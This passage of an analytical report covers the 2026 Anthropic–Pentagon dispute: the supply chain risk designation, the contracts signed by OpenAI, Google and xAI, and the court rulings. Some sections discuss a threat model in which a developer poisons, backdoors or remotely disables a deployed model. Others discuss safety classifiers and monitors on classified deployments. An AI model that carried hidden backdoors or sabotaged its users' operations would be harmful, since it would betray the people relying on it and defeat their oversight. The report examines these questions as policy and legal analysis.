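Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations, and says it proposed contract language disclaiming any veto over them. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy, and traced Michael's complaint to the company's offer to allow exceptions.

The two accounts may describe the same offer. A supplier would see its willingness to consider exceptions as making a ban more flexible, but to an officer responding to a missile attack, it means calling a company in San Francisco for permission to defend the country. It is easy to see why Michael objected.

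But the call would have settled only whether the use broke the contract. An officer who skipped it would still have had a working copy of Claude, and if the model refused, a call could not have changed that in time. It is also doubtful that the ban covered this case. A missile has nobody on board, and the Pentagon's directive exempts operator-supervised missile defences from its special review of autonomous weapons. A contract could have stated expressly that the ban did not apply to missile defence.

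### A question about an operation

Michael also told the district court that an Anthropic executive, in a remark to a firm that supplies the Pentagon with operational software, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology in a military operation. In its account, the court did not name the executive or the operation. The operation may have been the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which the military reportedly used Claude.

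It is also unclear what the executive asked. The district court could not tell whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the task, about law or morality, or about something else. The appeals court described the episode more seriously, as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. It said the dispute left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Both courts relied on the government's account of a remark made to a third party.

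Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model can check compliance only by asking someone, but the Pentagon took the question as a warning. A contract could have set out who may ask, when, and what happens to the operation in the meantime.

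### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. According to Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the models were insecure. At the end of the meeting, he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

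Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. They are not fully contradictory, because a military can depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more alarming. But forcing Anthropic to build the Pentagon's next model would have been a strange remedy for suspected sabotage.

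Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said publicly that the government wanted unrestricted lawful use to keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", and that no company would dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon then sent new contract language overnight. Anthropic said the language looked like a compromise but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (Fortune, 2026). Whether this complaint was fair depends on the draft's wording. For instance, a clause that banned mass surveillance "except as permitted by law" would prohibit only surveillance that was already illegal.

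Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its contractors. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that it could not "in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted.

### Four orders in a week

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He called the company "radical left" and "woke", and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and said its true aim was a veto over military operations. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

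Two more formal orders followed. They differed from the posts in an important respect, which was how much of Anthropic's business they covered.

| Order | Who had to act | What it barred | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology | At once; six months for the Pentagon and similar users |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company doing business with the military | "Any commercial activity with Anthropic" | At once |
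| Supply chain risk designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Buying from Anthropic for the Pentagon; using Claude on Pentagon contracts | At once |
| Removal order, 5 or 6 March | Pentagon offices and contractors | Claude on any Pentagon system or contract | Within 180 days |

Hegseth's post barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even to answer its civilian customers' emails, but the formal designation barred Claude only from the firm's work for the Army. Anthropic received the designation on 4 March, in notices that cited two separate laws, and filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The district court dates the removal order to 5 March, but Anthropic's brief and the appeals court's chronology, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), date it to 6 March. Either date puts the end of the 180 days at the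 start of September.

Civilian agencies moved faster than the Pentagon. On the day of the posts, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the government's shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff in an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. During the following week, the Treasury removed it, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

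Most of these agencies had no connection with the two disputed uses. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, for example, regulates the mortgage-finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and its director announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Fortune (2026) reported that the military went on using the model in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets.

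### The reasons in the Michael memorandum

Michael set out the government's written reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after the two posts. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the chief information officer then recommended the designation. The district court found that the memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation.

Michael first argued that AI models are opaque and "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", so the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if it believed that the military had crossed one of the company's limits. In his view, Anthropic was trying to give itself an "operational veto" by writing such strict limits into its terms.

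Michael acknowledged that the risk had at first been "potentially manageable". He listed four developments that had made it unacceptable:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that would restrict the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. It claimed a role in approving operational decisions.
3. It used the negotiations for its own public relations and became "increasingly hostile" through the press.
4. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly allowed.

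Under Michael's argument, the military should act before a supplier sabotages a weapon, so it does not need proof that Anthropic had already tampered with anything. Anthropic shapes Claude's values in training, and nobody can fully inspect the result. If its leaders believe strongly enough that some lawful operations are wrong, they have a motive to make the model fail at them. On a podcast in March 2026, Michael said that a rogue developer could "poison the model", train it to hallucinate on purpose or teach it to ignore instructions.

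The memorandum's evidence that Anthropic would do this is much weaker. Its claims about the approval role and the questioned operation rest on the two disputed conversations. Its complaint about the press is one-sided. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and spoke to The New York Times in February. But anonymous officials had also been briefing reporters, Hegseth had said in public that the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and the Pentagon had called Amodei a liar with a God complex.

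Anthropic argues that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms and tampered with the model in secret. This is a good point but not a complete answer, since a company might refuse openly and still come to resent how the customer uses its product. The government's lawyers told the district court in March that none of the measures would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the term. Accepting it would not have made Claude easier to inspect, so by that account the Pentagon was treating acceptance as evidence of loyalty. In later filings, the lawyers said the Pentagon feared a secretly altered model regardless of what its contract said.

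Michael also did not discuss narrower remedies. The Pentagon could have let its contract with Anthropic lapse, or removed Claude only from systems that might involve autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

Michael also had a possible conflict of interest. Financial disclosures show that he had held stock in xAI, which competed with Anthropic for the same work, according to The Next Web. This does not show that the stock influenced him. Michael said on the podcast that he was not biased and wanted every company's models.

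### "Very close"

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Anthropic received notice of the designation later that day.

It is hard to believe that Michael was ready to sign a contract with a company he thought likely to sabotage American forces. The district court drew the same conclusion, and suggested that Michael had been negotiating privately while Hegseth and the president punished the company in public. A more favourable reading is that Michael may have expected the contract to remove the threat, because Anthropic would have no reason to interfere once it accepted the Pentagon's authority in writing. That fits what the lawyers said in March, but not Michael's own description of the threat as "fully mature".

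The decision to keep Claude running for up to six months is also hard to explain. If Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a battle, relying on it during the Iran war was especially dangerous. The decision makes sense if the Pentagon knew that its installed copy could not change and worried only about the next version, but Michael warned about both in his memorandum.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of a deal that would have satisfied both sides. Some officials still wanted Claude for warfighting and cyber defence, and credited Anthropic with much of the American lead over China, which they estimated at six to 12 months.

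A leak on 4 March made an agreement harder. The Information published a message that Amodei had written to staff on 27 February, in which he called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them was lies. He also wrote that the administration disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei apologised for the message within two days. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the leak, so the leak cannot explain it, but it probably did not help Michael persuade his superiors to reverse it.

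### The award and the business at risk

The Pentagon cancelled the July 2025 agreement. According to a case summary for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the notice of 4 March. The agreement was then less than eight months into its two-year term. It is unclear how much the Pentagon had paid by then, or whether it had committed more than the initial $2 million.

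Anthropic told the district court that if all the restrictions stood, it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the award's ceiling and a thousand times the sum committed at signing.

The losses could spread so widely because many companies sell to both the military and the public. A software firm might earn 5 per cent of its income from the Pentagon and use Claude in the rest of its business. Under Hegseth's post, it would have to give up one or the other, and replacing Claude would usually be easier. Read literally, the post also threatened Anthropic's own suppliers. Amazon and Google do business with the military, and Anthropic's court filing lists both as owners of at least a tenth of its stock.

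Some customers reacted before they knew which rules applied. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with questions about the government's measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that contractors were struggling with products that already contained work done with Claude. Finding all the code that Claude had helped write, and deciding whether to remove it, could take months.

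The estimate of billions comes from Anthropic, which had to show harm to win in court. Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, because the designation applied only to Claude's use in Pentagon contracts. The appeals court cited that statement in an April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), and found the amount of the harm "not fully clear". The court also pointed to signs that the refusal had helped the company, citing Amodei's statements to staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store.

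Both of Anthropic's statements can be true. Amodei was describing the formal designation, while the estimate was based on Anthropic losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors, as demanded in the two posts. A few large contractors can also account for far more revenue than thousands of small customers. On 26 March the district court temporarily blocked the two posts and one of the two designations, so Anthropic's rapid sales growth that spring does not show what the full restrictions would have cost.

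## The terms the other developers accepted in 2026

When the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic in February 2026, it had no ready replacement for Claude on its classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI were supplying models for unclassified work and had lifted their ordinary safeguards for it, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). One source told Axios that the "all lawful use" term hardly mattered for unclassified work, because staff would mostly use the models to make slides faster. The term mattered much more on the classified networks, where the military plans operations, and officials insisted that any new supplier accept it. All three companies had signed within ten weeks.

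### xAI signs first

By 19 February xAI had told the Pentagon that it accepted all lawful use "at any classification level", according to Axios' sources. On 23 February a defence official confirmed that the company had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems (Axios, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). When Hegseth met Amodei the next day, he could already point to a competitor that had agreed.

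Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the text of their agreement. Public information about it comes from officials and the press, and xAI did not answer Axios' questions. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the agreement as having no apparent restrictions, which is consistent with xAI never having announced any limit on military work.

The three companies differed more in which work they sought, since a company that accepts "any lawful use" of its existing model can still decline to build a new product. xAI was the only frontier developer to bid fully in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection. Tom's Hardware reported that Google withdrew in February, after an internal ethics review, from a $100 million challenge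 to build voice-controlled drone swarms, which appears to be the same contest.

### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Contract papers obtained by The Intercept show that the Pentagon expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, which began with $2 million, to authorize the use of the company's technology on classified networks.

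OpenAI published part of the text on 28 February, along with its reasons. It argued that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI too, and said it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. It also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the developers. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

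The company named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The published clauses are more qualified:

- The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.
- It may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
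- It may not hand the system other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules.
- It must rigorously test any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, under Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023.
- In intelligence work, it must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, FISA, Executive Order 12333 (the main presidential order on intelligence) and directives that require a defined foreign-intelligence purpose.
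- It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".
- It may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing of civilians, and other laws permit.

Critics noted that the surveillance clause covered only "private information". Axios pointed out that this left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. An agency could have argued that phone records sold openly are not private, and that monitoring approved by a supervisor is not "unconstrained".

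OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. In a message to staff on 2 March, Altman wrote that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published two more sentences that day. In the first, the parties agree that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data.

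OpenAI also said the Pentagon had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a new agreement. The published clauses do not include this promise. When Axios reported on the new wording, nobody had formally signed it. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but the full text is still not public.

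### Whether the wording only restates the law

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a detailed critique of OpenAI's agreement, argues that the laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. Fortune (2026) reported similar doubts among legal and policy experts. OpenAI's clauses add no new prohibitions if they only refer back to those laws and rules.

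The critics are right about weapons, because OpenAI's clause does not change the existing limits. Once senior officials have approved the drone in the valley under Directive 3000.09, no rule requires a human to control each strike, so the clause would let a model pick which missile launchers to destroy. Without that approval, the directive already bars the Pentagon from fielding the drone. OpenAI could, however, sue over a breach of the clause.

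OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen it. The company's head of national security said that "all lawful use" meant lawful at the time of signing. Astral Codex Ten replies that contract law does not usually work this way. The published text gives OpenAI some support, because the sentence about testing cites the directive by date. But the sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", which a later secretary could argue means the policy in force at that time.

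The amendment addresses much of the criticism about surveillance. The Pentagon maintains that the law lets it buy Americans' data, so a clause that forbids tracking people with bought data goes beyond the law as the Pentagon reads it. A government lawyer could argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to what is already illegal. But that reading would make the mention of commercially acquired data almost pointless, and courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a contract with no effect. An analyst who used bought records to compile a list of protesters would be tracking them deliberately, and would probably break the contract. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still exempt incidental collection.

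This makes the Pentagon's position harder to understand, because it had told Anthropic that no supplier could restrict a lawful use and then accepted OpenAI's restriction on a probably lawful one. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and that OpenAI had engaged in reasonable discussion while Anthropic pursued "personal vendettas". OpenAI offered another explanation, that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal anyway. If so, officials may have thought they were conceding nothing. They may also have cared more about who could interrupt an operation than about the wording of the ban.

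### Where the model runs and who watches it

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because other developers had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That description is partly fair for Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block a request. OpenAI relies on three controls in addition to the agreement's wording.

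The first is that OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud and does not install it on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model installed on such a device. The cloud requirement is a real obstacle, because a drone that depends on a distant data centre is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that current language models are too slow and too large to embed in something like a drone. But the software that selects a target does not have to be on the weapon. A model in a data centre could study images of the valley, choose a launcher and send its coordinates to a missile battery that fires automatically. The cloud requirement would not prevent this, so OpenAI would have to rely on its safeguards to stop it.

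Those safeguards are the second control. OpenAI says it runs and updates the classifiers itself, and will not supply models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". Axios reported that all three companies had lifted their ordinary safeguards on unclassified systems. Both accounts can be true only if OpenAI kept the safeguards it considers essential.

The papers The Intercept obtained leave the question open. The amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the Pentagon blacked out all of it. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of the contract. That version has the same number as the one containing the phrase "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. These details are a reason to check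 OpenAI's account that it rejected the phrase against the signed text, but they do not disprove it, since two drafts can share a number.

As a third control, OpenAI promises to have engineers with security clearances on site and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The February amendment lets the Pentagon place OpenAI engineers in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. An engineer there could notice a team building a list of protesters. But the amendment describes the engineers' job as helping government staff install and use the system, and an engineer who saw something troubling in classified work could not simply describe it to colleagues without clearances. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close collaboration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set.

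If the Pentagon breaks the agreement, OpenAI says it could terminate it, "as with any contract". It has not published the termination clause.

### Google's agreement of April

Google signed an AI deal with the Pentagon on 27 April. A spokesperson called it an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The November agreement was probably the contract behind GenAI.mil, which launched with Gemini a month later.

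Google has not published the terms. The Information, a technology news site, reported them from a single anonymous source. A source also confirmed the deal and its "all lawful use" standard to Axios, for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The reported terms are these:

- The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".
- Two uses are ones the system "is not intended for" and "should not be used for": mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons. The sentence ends with a qualifier, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
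- Google gets no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google will help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says that "should not be used for" carries no legal weight. The Pentagon would know that such a use was unwelcome, but it would not breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire. It is also unclear whether the words about oversight apply to surveillance as well. If they do, Google has not discouraged mass surveillance of Americans that is conducted with appropriate human oversight.

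Bullock sees the clause on safety settings as another difference between Google's terms and OpenAI's. If a filter stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to help remove it. For the Pentagon, this solves the problem that Michael kept raising with Anthropic. A unit whose request Gemini blocks can demand a fix, and Google cannot refuse because it disapproves of the operation.

Google said it was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also said it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". This wording nearly matches the contract's and has the same ambiguity.

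### The three agreements compared

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses named as off limits | Domestic surveillance of Americans; directing autonomous weapons, and other high-stakes decisions, where the rules require a human | None firmly; mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight are "not intended" | None reported |
| Does the limit go beyond existing law? | Probably, on bought data; not on weapons | The wording might, but it probably does not bind | No limit known |
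| Who judges a breach? | No published procedure; OpenAI says it can verify compliance itself | No reported procedure; Google has no veto over lawful operations | Not known |
| What may the developer do? | Block requests and terminate, by its own account | Object, but not veto | Not known |
| Does the developer control the safeguards? | Yes, by its own account | It must help adjust them on request | Not known |
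| Source of the terms | Extracts published by OpenAI; redacted contract papers | Press reports from an anonymous source | Officials and press reports |

This evidence suggests that Google gave up more than OpenAI did. Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence calling Google's terms "strictly weaker". Bullock cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was public, and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

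None of the papers released to The Intercept about Google or xAI contains a section on oversight. This is weak evidence about the two companies' classified agreements, because the government had released a classified agreement only for OpenAI and still had to give The Intercept the others.

Anthropic's two restrictions were broader as written than any of these terms. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare applied whether or not Pentagon policy required human control. But OpenAI, if its account is accurate, can block a forbidden request as someone makes it, which Anthropic could never do on Claude Gov. OpenAI's combination of a clause on bought data and a working filter might protect people better in the case of the analyst's list of protesters, but Anthropic's outright ban was stronger in the case of the drone in the valley.

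### Employees' objections

During the February dispute, more than 900 Google employees publicly asked the company to support Anthropic's limits. On 27 April, the day Google signed, employees sent a new letter to Sundar Pichai. The Next Web counted more than 560 signatures and The Decoder more than 600, many of them from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. By early May the total was around 1,000, according to one DeepMind researcher.

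The signatories wanted Google to reject all classified work, a much stricter limit than Anthropic's. They argued that Google's representatives could not know how the military was using a model on a classified network, so no contract could guarantee that the model caused no harm. If Google has no way to inspect those uses, this is a serious objection to any usage policy. But rejecting all classified work would also exclude harmless tasks, such as tracking spare parts for a secret aircraft.

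Google kept the contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. In 2018, a staff revolt helped end its part in Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder, and that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal, because management had never clearly announced it.

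Nolan reported that OpenAI faced dissent among its staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. OpenAI reopened its contract within three days. It had publicly claimed to share Anthropic's limits, so critics could compare its published clauses with that claim. Google's staff had no official text to examine, and the company had dropped its specific pledges on weapons and surveillance a year earlier.

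### Eight suppliers, and the position by December

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks and added Oracle later that day, Breaking Defense reported. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the other seven as SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. All eight agreed to supply their technology for "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified information.

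The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one. It also praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", a description that excludes Anthropic. In a letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

Of the eight companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds that host other companies' models, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released any model. The cloud companies' terms matter because Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's clauses and safeguards would apply if the Pentagon used those models through Microsoft's agreement.

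Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reported that one of the companies, which it did not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The Pentagon's announcement did not mention any limit beyond the law. In a letter dated 6 July, Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether they were identical, whether the Pentagon had offered anyone terms that it had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's contract language had changed since February.

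Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August. OpenAI had published its surveillance clauses as part of an agreement for classified environments, and it is unclear whether they also cover this unclassified site. Phone records bought from a broker need not be classified, so GenAI.mil might be where an analyst would use them.

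As of 11 September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, and officials described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Such tuning can change what a model refuses to do even if the contract stays the same.

In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI had put Zier, who has Pentagon experience, in charge of its limits on military use. She should understand military requests from the Pentagon's perspective, but whether she can block one depends on how much control over the safeguards OpenAI secured in its contract.

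## What the courts decided about punishing a refusal

Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts on 9 March 2026. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled that the government had punished the company illegally. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic. Both courts considered the same refusal and angry posts, and much the same reasons from Emil Michael. But the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and each court ruled on only one designation.

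### Two laws, two courts

One of the laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252, protects the military's most sensitive computer systems. Congress passed it in 2010, worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law addresses the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A typical case would be a chip maker that hides an off switch in a military radio for a foreign spy service.

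The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit quotes the law's wider definition of the risk, which is that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The person does not have to be an adversary, and "manipulate" is a more neutral word than "subvert".

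| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of any federal agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon may exclude | A supplier's products from national-security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces and weapons | A supplier of information technology from Pentagon contracts, and from subcontracts for Pentagon work |
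| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; an agency may delay this in an urgent case |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither law covers a contractor's unrelated business, so a firm that sells boots to the Army may use Claude for its civilian customers whichever designation is in force. The government's lawyers read section 3252 even more narrowly, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They told the trial court that a contractor could use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national-security system. The Pentagon would need some other authority to forbid that.

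The last row of the table shows why there were two cases. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the section 4713 designation and filed a complaint in California the same day. The complaint covered the section 3252 designation and the posts by President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The split favoured the Pentagon because Anthropic had to win both cases to get back into the Pentagon's supply chain.

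### The first rulings, in March and April

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, blocking the two posts and the section 3252 designation until a court decides the case. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the statute lets the government brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. But she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order.

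On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to a case summary for the court, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The denial did not settle who was right, because an emergency stay requires much more than a plausible case. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and held the argument on 19 May.

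From April, the Department of Veterans Affairs could use Claude again and the boot maker could keep it, but a defence contractor still could not involve Anthropic in its work for the Army. OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) noted that the Pentagon went on calling the company a supply chain risk after losing in California in August. The Pentagon was not necessarily defying Judge Lin, because the designation under the other law was still in force.

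### Judge Lin's judgment of 27 August

Judge Lin decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Anthropic won on almost every claim.

Judge Lin began with the claim of retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in speech protected by the First Amendment, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government argued that Anthropic had not engaged in speech, only bargained over a contract. Lin replied that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, as the Supreme Court has held for public-sector unions, and that Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using frontier AI.

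She judged the motive by what officials had written and when. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had complained in his memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The two posts appeared the day after Dario Amodei published his refusal, before anyone had written the formal findings.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Judge Lin gave two reasons why it had not proved this. The government's lawyers said that the Pentagon feared a secretly altered model regardless of what the contract allowed, so by their account signing would not have protected the company. The Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a risk.

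The lawyers' statement is strong evidence against them, because refusing the term can hardly explain the penalty if accepting it would not have prevented the penalty. The Pentagon's two years of acceptance are weaker evidence. It only began demanding "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, so its earlier tolerance is a poor guide to how it would treat a supplier that refused a term it had come to consider essential.

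Courts usually give the government more leeway over its contractors' speech than over the general public's. Judge Lin held that this leeway did not apply because the government had gone far beyond managing its own contracts. She also held that Anthropic would win even if the leeway applied. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

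On **due process**, she held that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting. Companies have a right to be considered for federal contracts, though not to receive them, and the government had taken that right away while officially labelling Anthropic a danger. She relied partly on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier about Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". Unless there is a real emergency, the government must tell a company what it plans to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The Michael memorandum was based on the mistaken assumption that Anthropic could access a deployed model, which Anthropic could have corrected in a single letter.

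She then held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. She wrote that Section 3252 concerns covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions" or is stubborn about a contract. If it did, the secretary could exclude anyone he found difficult. She accepted that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about risk, but found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage in this case.

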